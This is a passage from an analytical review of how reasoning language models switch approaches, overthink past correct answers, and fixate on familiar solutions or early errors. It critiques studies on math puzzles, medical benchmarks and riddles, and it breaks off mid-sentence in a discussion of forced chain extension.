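The penalty discourages every early switch, including switches away from bad ideas. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to be more selective in *SmartSwitch*. Their program detects switching words, and a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps scores the thought that has just ended. If the score is above 0.70, the program deletes the switch, adds a note calling the idea promising, and has the original model continue from there. It does this at most three times per problem.

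Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 4 to 11 points across five models. Selecting which switches to intervene at mattered. When the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit, the smallest model scored 18.9% on the 2025 AIME, slightly below the 20.0% it scored with no intervention.

The gains are suspiciously sensitive to the threshold, though. QwQ-32B scored 79.5% without help and 86.7% with the threshold at 0.70, but only 73.3% with it at 0.69 or 0.71. A real ability to spot good ideas would not disappear after such a small change. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 attempts, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two AIME contests equals a whole number of problems out of 30, as it would if each came from a single attempt. Luck and tuning to the test may account for much of the improvement.

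Peng and colleagues trained models to persist instead. They took individual thoughts from a model's chains, blocked words such as "wait" and "but", and had the model continue to an answer. When the answer was right, they trained the model to prefer this continuation to the original text, which had moved on to something else. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, and chains became 19–35% shorter.

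A model trained to persist might also cling to bad ideas, so the researchers tested how often models recovered when forced to begin with wrong first thoughts. After training, the share of continuations that escaped the bad start rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B, so learning to persist evidently did not make escape harder. But about three-quarters or more of the continuations still failed, which the lock-in view also predicts, although some of the problems may have been too hard for the models.

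### What abandoned ideas cost

The best test of the underthinking diagnosis uses puzzles where a program can check whether an approach could still succeed. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which a player combines numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step of a chain into an operation, such as assuming something, deriving a result or rejecting an option. A program then arranged the steps in a tree and checked whether a correct solution was still reachable from each branch.

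About half of the switches marked by words like "Alternatively" were justified, because the branch the model left was already a dead end. Leaving a branch that could still have worked mostly wasted time. The typical detour took up about a fifth of the chain, but chains with such a detour were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length on the same task (the odds were 1.07 times as high). The model usually came back to the branch or found another way.

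False steps did more damage. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high in chains containing a result that the earlier steps did not permit, and the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these results. This fits the lock-in view better than the underthinking view. However, the evidence comes from one small model on puzzles with clear rules, and the underthinking labels are uncertain, since expert reviewers agreed with only 32% of them even when they could see the history of the branch.

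### Reasoning past the right answer

One kind of abandonment did lose correct answers in Li and colleagues' puzzles. Between a sixth and a third of the failed chains contained a complete, correct solution, but the model kept searching or checking and then usually gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking and measured it on a wider range of questions. They split each chain into steps at its line breaks and cut it off after each step. At each cut they added a sentence saying the answer had suddenly become clear, which made the model answer. They counted a chain as harmful overthinking if any early answer was right but the final answer was wrong. The table shows the share of all questions on which this happened for five models that reason about images.

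| Model | AI2D (diagrams) | MMStar (general images) | MathVista (math with images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 12.3% | 14.2% |

The rates were higher for two models working on text alone. Qwen3 reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME. For InternS1, the figures were 20.3% and 33.3%. Qwen3 got 41.7% of the AIME problems wrong overall, so it had reached the right answer in about four in five of its failures there.

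This measure is easy to satisfy, because one right answer at any cut is enough. Qwen3's AIME chains averaged 372 steps, so the model had hundreds of chances to name the right number, perhaps as one candidate among several. Luck is a bigger concern on GPQA, where a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually pick the correct option. Luck explains less of the AIME result, because answers there range from 0 to 999.

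The researchers then had another model compare the last correct point in each image-based chain with its ending. Most of the models had misread the image or drawn an unsupported conclusion, and arithmetic slips were never the most common cause. In one puzzle, a model correctly counted six bricks, but late in the chain it wrongly reported that two bricks were missing and changed its answer to five. More persistence would have helped, which supports the underthinking view's advice even though the model had already finished the problem.

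Stopping earlier can make results worse. When Caldarella and colleagues ended chains once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The rule probably ended some chains before the model could correct its mistakes.

### A first guess that keeps causing doubt

A model may keep questioning a correct result because it conflicts with the model's initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured such guesses by making models answer without reasoning, 64 times per question, and compared them with the models' answers after a full reasoning chain. For example, when asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess two. When it reasons, it correctly finds three but then checks again.

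The researchers tested three models on letter counting, logic and competition math. Chains were 21–43% longer in the half of the questions where the guess and final answer differed most than in the other half. In the cases the researchers examined more closely, the models took about equally long to reach a first answer whether the difference was large or small, so the extra text came after that answer. This makes it less likely that the chains were longer simply because the questions were harder.

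They also changed the guesses directly by training a 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about letter counts it had previously guessed well. Its chains on those questions averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after similar training on unrelated false statements. Training on true statements shortened its chains on questions it had guessed badly, to 412 tokens compared with 601. A wrong first guess can therefore cause extra reflection, at least on this simple task.

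In another test, the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model reached its first answer. The model wrote 31–53% less after that point, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Dang and colleagues argue that looking back at the question brings back the guess. But the chain could also be shorter because the model can no longer check its reading of the question.

If they are right, some of the model's apparent readiness to change approach comes from a first guess that persists. The model runs one check after another because that guess still competes with what it has worked out since.

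### Many methods, one assumption

The two diagnoses can be true of the same chain. Suppose a problem asks how many games a league of six teams plays if every pair of teams meets three times. The answer is 45. A model misreads the problem and assumes that each pair meets once. It tries three methods:

- It multiplies 6 teams by 5 opponents and halves the result, because each game involves two teams. This gives 15.
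- It goes through the teams in order and counts only the new pairings, 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15.
- It draws a hexagon with a team at each corner and counts the lines between corners. There are 6 sides and 9 diagonals, which again makes 15.

The model has switched twice and now has three methods that agree, so it answers 15. A judge who knows that the answer is 45 would probably call the first method promising, since multiplying its result by three gives 45. This is underthinking by Wang and colleagues' standard. It is also lock-in, because the model keeps the false assumption throughout. A penalty on switching would not help, since the model would stay with its first method and still get 15. If it reread the problem and corrected the assumption, any of the three methods would give 45.

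Real chains can look like this too. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a model that reached a contradiction on a 2025 AIME problem and restarted its analysis. It made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and repeated this cycle several more times. The models in the CAPTCHA study likewise questioned their wrong beliefs in most failed attempts but seldom gave them up.

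An approach can keep affecting the chain even after the model has dropped it. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, took 240 wrong chains, cut each one at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue, with the branch either left in or deleted. Deleting the last failed branch raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Because the cut came right where the branch ended, some continuations may have continued the failed branch instead of trying a new approach. Still, the result suggests that a failed approach can influence the model after it switches to another.

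The diagnoses do conflict when a model leaves a sound approach or a correct answer. Persistence would help in those cases but hurt when the approach is bad. The same models can show both patterns, depending on task difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models often solved easy puzzles early and then explored wrong solutions. On the hardest puzzles, they often fixated on an early wrong solution and spent their remaining tokens on it.

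### Telling a change of method from a change of assumption

Counting switches cannot distinguish correcting an error from only changing the method. The labeling instructions in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, count it as a shift both when a model drops a wrong assumption after a contradiction and when a model solving x² − 5x − 14 = 0 moves from completing the square to factoring.

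A better measure would list the assumptions in each new attempt and compare them with the problem statement. Li and colleagues' tree partly does this by recording assumptions separately from the results that follow from them. But it requires puzzles with a limited number of possibilities, so it would not work for open-ended mathematics.

Forcing the model to answer early, as Caldarella and colleagues did, is an easier way to get a clue. If a researcher forces an answer just before every switch and several methods lead to the same wrong number, as in the league example, the methods probably share a mistake. Different wrong numbers would be harder to interpret, since each new method can add its own error.

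Researchers could test the cause directly by making a model continue from a prepared opening. They would take a failed chain and write four versions of its opening, using either the original method or a new one, and either keeping the false assumption or correcting it. They would then compare how often the model recovers from the error. If correcting the assumption helps and changing the method does not, the model is fixated on the assumption, however often it switches methods. Feng and colleagues deleted whole branches, which removes the method and its assumptions together, so their approach cannot show which of the two was causing the failure.

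## The case that stronger reasoning reduces fixation

On a third view, fixation is mostly a weakness of models that reason poorly. When a problem looks familiar, a model that answers at once will often give the familiar answer. Reasoning first gives it a chance to notice the detail that makes that answer wrong. If this is right, fixation should become rarer as models improve, and long reasoning chains help reduce it.

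The evidence comes mainly from tests designed to produce an Einstellung effect in models. These tests are stronger evidence the better they separate fixation from other causes of failure, such as lacking the knowledge to solve the problem.

### Quiz walls and missing numbers

An early test used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 words into four groups of four. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) chose these puzzles for *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* because the show's writers plant words that seem to belong together but don't. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which suggests a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Chelsea, Canal Street and Darlinghurst in a group of gay neighborhoods.

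Contestants solved 285 of 494 walls. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, solved seven at best. The researchers then made two versions of the puzzle set with fewer red herrings. They made the first by swapping groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the planned overlaps. They built the second from WordNet, a database of English words, using groups such as synonyms.

| Version | Walls GPT-4 solved, at best | Groups GPT-4 found, at best |
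|---|---|---|
| Original walls | 7 | 272 |
| Groups swapped between walls | 68 | 655 |
| New walls from WordNet | 471 | 1,926 |

The jump to 471 is weak evidence about red herrings, because sorting synonyms is also much easier than recognizing snooker players or radio presenters. The swapped walls are a fairer comparison, since they contain the same groups as the originals. GPT-4 solved about ten times as many of these as of the originals, but still failed on 86%. So red herrings did hurt performance, but obscure knowledge and wordplay were probably the bigger obstacle. Alavi Naeini and colleagues did not have the models reason step by step, so their results are a starting point for the third view rather than a test of it.

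Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to Luchins's design. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models six problems like 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which take several steps, and six like 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel and leave 5 + 9. Practice on the first kind should make a solver overlook the shortcut in the second.

Accuracy on the shortcut problems mostly stayed the same or rose after this practice. With or without it, the models took three steps when the prompt told them to reason and one step when it did not. The practice therefore can't have caused the three steps, which the researchers interpret as a mental set because people solve these problems in one.

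The design could not have shown much more. The long method also solves the shortcut problems, as it does with Luchins's jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, so a right answer doesn't show whether the model noticed the shortcut. There were only six problems of each kind, so one answer changes a score by about 0.17. The published key also has three wrong answers. For example, it gives 15 for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, when the answer is 19. If the grading used this key, a perfect model would have scored 0.83 on the long problems and 0.66 on the shortcut ones. GPT-4o got exactly these scores in every condition where it reasoned step by step, so it may have solved every problem, which would leave no room for an effect to appear. Also, none of the three models tested was a reasoning model.

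### A patient without a brain

The strongest support for the third view comes from mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions. Each pairs a cue that normally calls for a standard response with a fact that makes that response useless. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the questions to a range of models and five physicians.

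One question describes a patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that make bleeding more likely, and has become less alert. This combination suggests bleeding in the brain, and the usual response is to order a CT scan of the head. But the patient also has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms. The researchers spell out the intended reasoning:

- A bleed in the brain requires a brain.
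- A patient with anencephaly has no brain.
- This patient therefore cannot have a bleed in the brain, and something else must explain the symptom.

The correct choice is to obtain more clinical information, and the scan is the tempting wrong answer. The second premise is a simplification, because babies with anencephaly usually have a brainstem. Most of these babies die within days, and hardly any doctor will meet such a patient, so the question mostly tests whether someone follows a logical constraint when habit suggests a different answer.

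Another question involves a blood pressure reading taken on the forehead, where it can't be measured. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrongly gave the standard response of checking the pressure again. The newer GPT-5.1 identified the reading as meaningless and based treatment on the patient's condition. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the mistake, because o1 ranks first on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, with 96.5% on a standard set of medical exam questions.

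The physicians worked in pediatrics, internal medicine and neurology, and had two hours for the test. Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days between runs to introduce variation. The reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with an average of 75%, while the physicians averaged 66%. The physicians' average did not differ significantly from that of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 Fast. But there were only five physicians, and their average had a confidence interval of 55–75%, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

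Models without long reasoning did much worse. This supports the third view more directly than the comparison with physicians does, although reasoning models often also differ from the others in age and training.

Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. They ran Claude Opus 4.1 on each question 15 times and called it reliably right or reliably wrong if at least 11 answers were right or at least 11 were wrong, which puts its success rate clearly above or below one half. The model was reliably right on 55% of the questions and reliably wrong on 25%, with mixed results on the rest. The researchers see this as evidence that strong reasoning models can avoid fixation where people are most prone to it.

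The model clearly does not share all of the physicians' errors. But the questions were chosen because physicians missed them, which guarantees that the physicians will look bad. Choosing the 20 questions that Claude missed most often would likewise favor the physicians. One physician's answer could also decide whether a question made the list.

There are other reasons for caution. "Seek more data" is an option in 53 of the 100 questions, so a model could improve wherever that option is correct merely by becoming more inclined to ask for information. The researchers introduced the benchmark in a 2025 paper, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in training. They also acknowledge that they have not formally validated mARC as a measure of the Einstellung effect. The chess study validated its measure by removing the familiar solution and showing that the players then found the other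 one. mARC has no matching questions without the misleading cue, so a wrong answer could have a cause other than fixation.

### Changing one fact in a case

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used matched cases and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a collection of simulated patients to build 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case that differ only in the evidence that decides between two diagnoses.

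In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative once had a collapsed lung. In the control case, the man has also had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism. The model tested on this pair diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

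Their main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed control cases for which the model wrongly repeated the diagnosis in the paired trap case. The table shows this rate for five models, along with their accuracy on the trap cases, which is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Control case right | Of these: trap case right | Of these: control diagnosis repeated | Of these: another wrong diagnosis |
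|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |

These rates are high partly because the cases are hard. The researchers kept only patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely according to the original data, and no model in the table got much more than half of the control cases right. A model that guessed between the two diagnoses would repeat the control diagnosis half the time. But all five models repeated it much more often than they switched to the correct one, which is a better sign of fixation. GPT-5 repeated it almost twice as often as it switched, and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times as often.

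Bad labels probably don't explain this. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them. Before that, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had read each trap case together with its new diagnosis, and at least two had to agree that the diagnosis fit. When tested, the same models often failed to find the new diagnosis, though they could evidently recognize many of these diagnoses when given them.

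GPT-5 also classified the errors of three models, including its own, and human experts checked a sample. In about 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive fact. In 43% it mentioned the fact but didn't analyze it enough, and in 22% it explained the fact away to fit the wrong diagnosis. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the remaining errors, but the three add up to 100%.) OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full reasoning chains, so these labels presumably describe only the reasoning in its answers.

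Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned common patterns too well, but their evidence is thin. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro combine high accuracy with high trap rates, but across all the models the researchers found no meaningful relationship between the two. Within the Qwen3 family, the trap rate was 54% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 43% for both larger ones. The two measures are also not independent, because a model that leans more toward the control diagnosis will be right more often on control cases and wrong more often on trap cases.

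The researchers also built a program that makes a model list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, including symptoms that should be present but aren't. It cut Qwen3-32B's trap rate from 43% to 38%, and to 34% when it could also use what it had learned from solved training cases. Better-organized reasoning helped, but the model still repeated the control diagnosis in about a third of the pairs.

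Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on mARC but had one of the highest trap rates on MedEinst, so the two tests must measure somewhat different things. The missing brain in the mARC question is hard to overlook and rules out the familiar answer. The old blood clot in the MedEinst case is one line in a long list of symptoms, most of which still fit a collapsed lung. mARC also lists the correct answer among its options, while MedEinst has 49 possible diagnoses. Sheridan and Reingold's chess players likewise dropped a familiar move when it was a blunder but kept it when it was second-best. Strong reasoning seems to protect models well against familiar answers that are plainly impossible, but much less against those that remain plausible.

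### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler kind of problem. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. The researchers changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain, since three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 adults.

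| | Genuine riddles | Versions without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on versions of the riddles with the trick removed. In 91% of their errors on these versions, they invented a clever explanation where a literal one was enough. Models also did worse on these versions when they knew the original riddle. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could complete the text from memory. When it could, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the version without the trick were 0.76 times as high.

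This is good evidence that models pick up habits from training, but weak evidence about whether reasoning overcomes them. The researchers report that no model used extended reasoning, and their prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. However, they explicitly switched reasoning off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and ran the other models on default settings. Google's Pro models normally reason by default, so the two Gemini models may have done some hidden reasoning anyway. If so, it had no consistent effect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop of the nine models and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest.

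The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized solution to resist, whereas the experts in the chess study went wrong because they knew the smothered mate. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart.

Models that reason at length can still make this kind of mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B falling back on familiar solutions when given subtly changed versions of well-known problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi or an AIME question. According to the paper, models sometimes understood the changed condition and then overrode it. Extra reasoning can't help much in such cases, because the model has already noticed the change.

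### How models start by default

If a model starts a familiar procedure before working out what the problem requires, it may miss an important difference between this problem and familiar ones. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) studied such defaults in about 192,000 reasoning chains, most of them from 16 open-weight models. They used GPT-4.1 to label each chain for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backward from the goal.

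The models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts toward a solution. They did so in 36% of chains on algorithmic problems, which have a fixed procedure, and in 45% on problems that call for a diagnosis and a remedy. The pattern most closely associated with correct answers instead began by picking out which features of the problem mattered. Starting this way may work better, but problems with obvious key features may also be easier.

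On 30 further problems, the researchers compared the models with people who thought aloud. When people were heading for a wrong answer, their reasoning usually became less coherent. The models' wrong chains remained almost as coherent as their right ones, and devoted 71% less of their reasoning to checking individual steps and 44% less to judging overall progress. The third view depends on a model detecting that its usual approach doesn't fit, but these models checked least in the chains that went wrong.

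Li, Kargupta and colleagues then wrote instructions based on the successful patterns and added them to the problems. For the five strongest models, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points overall and by 9.7 points on open-ended problems without a clear procedure. For the five weakest, it fell by 3.6 points. This suggests that more capable models can approach problems better than they usually do, but only when told how.

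The gain on open-ended problems is less certain, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the patterns into instructions and also wrote the reference answers for problems with no checkable solution. Its instructions may have made the models' answers more like its own, and the grader would have rewarded that similarity. The largest gain, 18.8 points, was on dilemmas, where this effect is most likely to matter.

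### Avoiding a bad start and recovering from one

All of these tests mainly measure whether a model can resist a habit it brings to the problem. A model that immediately notices that a patient has no brain never commits to the scan, so its success doesn't show what it would do if its reasoning chain had started with a plan to order the scan.

Improvement on these tests would still matter in practice. Suppose a model starts with a wrong approach on 40% of problems and stays wrong in 80% of those cases. It fails on 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of problems. If better reasoning cuts wrong starts to 10%, failures fall to 8%, even though the model recovers from wrong starts at the same rate. Both the third view and the lock-in view would then be partly right.

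Something similar may already have happened in mathematics, where extra reasoning training seems to have helped two of Liao and colleagues' models solve problems more than it helped them recover from a wrong first step. Researchers could test for this on mARC by planting the familiar but wrong plan at the start of the chain, using only questions that the model normally gets right.

The mARC results include 15 runs per question. Of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably wrong on five and had mixed results on four. The five consistent failures suggest a habit from training, while the mixed results may depend on how each chain began. Comparing the right and wrong chains on those four questions would show whether, in the wrong ones, the model settled on the familiar response early or considered the decisive fact and later dismissed it.

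## Whether length, the early error or difficulty is to blame

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come from longer chains than right ones. Length itself may be the cause, since every extra step is another chance to go wrong. The cause may instead be an early error, with the model then writing many more steps to try to make it work. Or neither may be the cause, because hard problems make models both write more and fail more often.

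If the length of the chain causes wrong answers, stopping sooner should help. If an early error causes them, deleting that error should correct the answer, however long the chain is. If the problem is too hard for the model, neither change will help much.

### What failed chains can't show

Suppose a model writes 100 chains and makes an early error in 30 of them. It recovers from six of these errors, and the other 24 chains fail. The 70 chains without an early error all succeed. Someone who reads only the failures will find 24 early errors and no recoveries, and may conclude that the model never recovers, although it recovered from 20% of its early errors.

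The failures would look the same if the model recovered much more often. At a recovery rate of 80%, only six chains fail, but all six contain an early error that the model never corrected. To tell the two rates apart, a researcher also needs the successful chains, which contain 24 recoveries at the 80% rate and six at the lower one. Figures based on failures alone, such as the 89% of wrong answers with a thinking trap, are therefore weak evidence of how often models recover.

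The training data of Chen and colleagues also contain successful chains, which allows a rough estimate of how often models recover from a trap. The researchers grouped 1,500 math problems by how many of four models solved them. Traps were more common on harder problems, partly because the researchers had discarded every wrong chain without a trap. When three of the four models solved a problem, about a quarter of its chains were wrong, and all of these had a trap. Traps appeared in 53% of the chains in this group, so about 28% of the chains had a trap and still ended correctly.

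| Models that solved the problem | Chains with a trap | Estimated share of trapped chains that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 of 4 | 74% | 32% |
| 1 of 4 | 89% | 16% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

The estimates assume that the filtering removed right and wrong chains equally. It probably removed more wrong ones, since 39% of chains remained for problems that no model solved, compared with 74% for the easiest group. If so, the true recovery rates were higher. The downward trend exists partly by definition, because a problem that more models solved must have more successful chains. But someone who read only the failures would have estimated a recovery rate near zero in every row.

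### Removing the early error

A better test is to delete the error and see whether the model then succeeds. Chen and colleagues cut trapped chains at the trap itself (which removed it), at later points where the model was doubting or checking its work, or at random points. They then had the model write the rest again. The table shows how often the new continuations reached the right answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Cut at the trap | Cut at a later self-check | Cut at a random point |
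|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 billion | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

The early error evidently matters. The 20-billion-parameter model succeeded in 6.7% of continuations from a later self-check and in 17.5% when the reasoning was cut at the trap instead, although the problems were no easier and the model was no more capable. But even with the trap removed, more than four in five continuations failed.

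The trap's true effect could be larger than the measured gain, because some cuts probably left the trap in place. A smaller model predicted where each trap was, and in a separate check it picked the exact segment in only 29% of the chains where it detected a trap. It came within three segments in 55%. But cutting at the trap also removes any later mistakes, which may account for some of the gain.

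The experiment also doesn't compare these results with how often each model solves the same problems from scratch. If the 20-billion-parameter model normally solves them about 18% of the time, then removing the trap restored all of its ability and the remaining failures are due to difficulty. If it normally solves half of them, something in the text before the trap was still hurting its performance.

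Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, provide that comparison for a small model. As part of their work on training models to recover from bad openings, they selected 131 math questions that all the models they were comparing answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. They had each model continue from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a wrong chain, 32 times per opening, and did the same with right chains. The untrained starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got these results:

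| Opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| First 30% of a wrong chain | 38.3% |
| First 30% of a right chain | 70.3% |

The researchers chose the chains by their outcome, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the relevant measure is how quickly accuracy approaches zero or 100%. Accuracy had fallen about a quarter of the way to zero after 30% of a wrong chain, and had risen 40% of the way to 100% after 30% of a right one. The problems were identical, so difficulty can't explain the clear difference the opening made, but most of what decided the outcome came later in the chain.

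Another version of the model, trained on new problems of medium difficulty, was more accurate when it started from scratch (53.1%) but lost more accuracy after the same share of a wrong chain (16.9 points compared with 12.0). Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where extra training improved problem solving more than recovery.

Early errors may do more damage than late ones partly because more steps depend on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors reached the answer 33.5% of the time when they came early in a chain, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% late. But when only three or four steps followed the error, late errors reached the answer about as often as early ones (30.6% and 29.4%).

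The type of task made a much bigger difference. Among late errors with three or four steps left, 38.1% carried through on BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that earlier models found difficult), compared with 4.8% on GSM8K (grade-school math problems). These tasks differ in more than difficulty, but an eightfold gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that position matters most.

Difficulty also affects whether a wrong start matters. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that on moderately hard puzzles, models usually tried wrong solutions first and found right ones later. Fixation was mainly a problem on the hardest puzzles, where the models might have failed from any start.

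### Long chains on the same problem

Hard problems call for longer chains. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that, for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the best chain length rose steadily from grade-school problems to advanced competition problems. Any study that pools easy and hard questions will therefore tend to find more errors in long chains, even if length does no harm.

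*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) used theory of mind tests, which ask what the people in a story know or believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks. The paper concludes that complexity triggers a harmful kind of slow thinking, but the same pattern would appear if the hardest questions produced both long responses and wrong answers.

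Comparing several chains for the same question removes this problem. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison for a range of models. On math benchmarks, the shortest chain for a question was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. Across all benchmarks, the longest chain was less accurate than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The comparison left out chains that hit the length limit, so endless loops don't explain the result.

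Feng and colleagues found much the same with ten models and 16 chains per question. After they subtracted each question's average length and accuracy, shorter chains were still more accurate for most models. The relationship was clearest on hard math questions. On easier ones, the results were mixed, and longer chains sometimes helped.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, then, but these comparisons still don't show that length causes errors. Errors could instead make the chain longer, because a model that takes a wrong path needs extra steps to detect the mistake, back out and try again.

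Feng and colleagues' other measurements support this reading. They calculated what share of a chain's steps belonged to attempts the model later abandoned. This share predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, in all ten models and in both math and science. They also generated 64 chains per problem and selected one. Selecting the chain with the smallest share of abandoned steps improved accuracy more than selecting the shortest. Length alone doesn't distinguish a chain that works through many necessary steps from an equally long one that recovers from several false starts.

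Models also write long chains when they don't need to. Caldarella and colleagues measured how many steps each model needed before it could give the right answer. The number was fairly consistent across models, and it was often very small even when the full chain was long. Unless many of these early answers were lucky guesses, this suggests that a long chain is poor evidence that a question was hard.

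He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sorted math questions by how often Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters solved them, to find out where chain length matters. Length made little difference on questions that a model solved more than 75% or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct chain and lower for shorter and longer chains.

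Some of this pattern comes from the method. Accuracy can't vary much with anything on questions that a model almost always or almost never solves. The researchers also measured each chain against the average length of the correct chains for that question. Correct chains naturally cluster around their own average, so accuracy would peak there whenever wrong chains vary more in length.

He and colleagues then changed length directly by training the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for short chains. Chains became shorter at every level of difficulty, and accuracy often rose on questions that the model had solved 25–50% of the time. They suggest that the longer responses had added steps that overrode correct reasoning. But the training also rewarded correct answers, which could explain the improvement.

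Rewarding length was less useful. Chains got longer, but late in training the added text tended to be more repetitive. Even the reward for short chains eventually had the opposite effect on the 4-billion-parameter model, making its wrong answers longer again.

### Forcing a chain to continue

Researchers can also change reasoning length without retraining the model. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* by replacing the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "Wait" each time it came up. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math.

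| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (normal stopping point) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

A moderate extension helped, but an extreme one hurt. The pattern was similar for the other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and on harder math.

Lock-in doesn't explain the decline well, because it should have made the model's answers more consistent as the chain grew longer, and they became less consistent. The researchers had the model answer repeatedly after the same chain and measured the spread of its final answers as entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same. On grade-school math, entropy rose from 0.23 at the normal stopping point to 2.79 after about 6,100 tokens.

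Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. Answers lie along a line and spread around a typical answer μ_π with standard deviation σ_π. The reward is highest at the correct answer μ_r and falls off over a distance σ_r. The average reward is then

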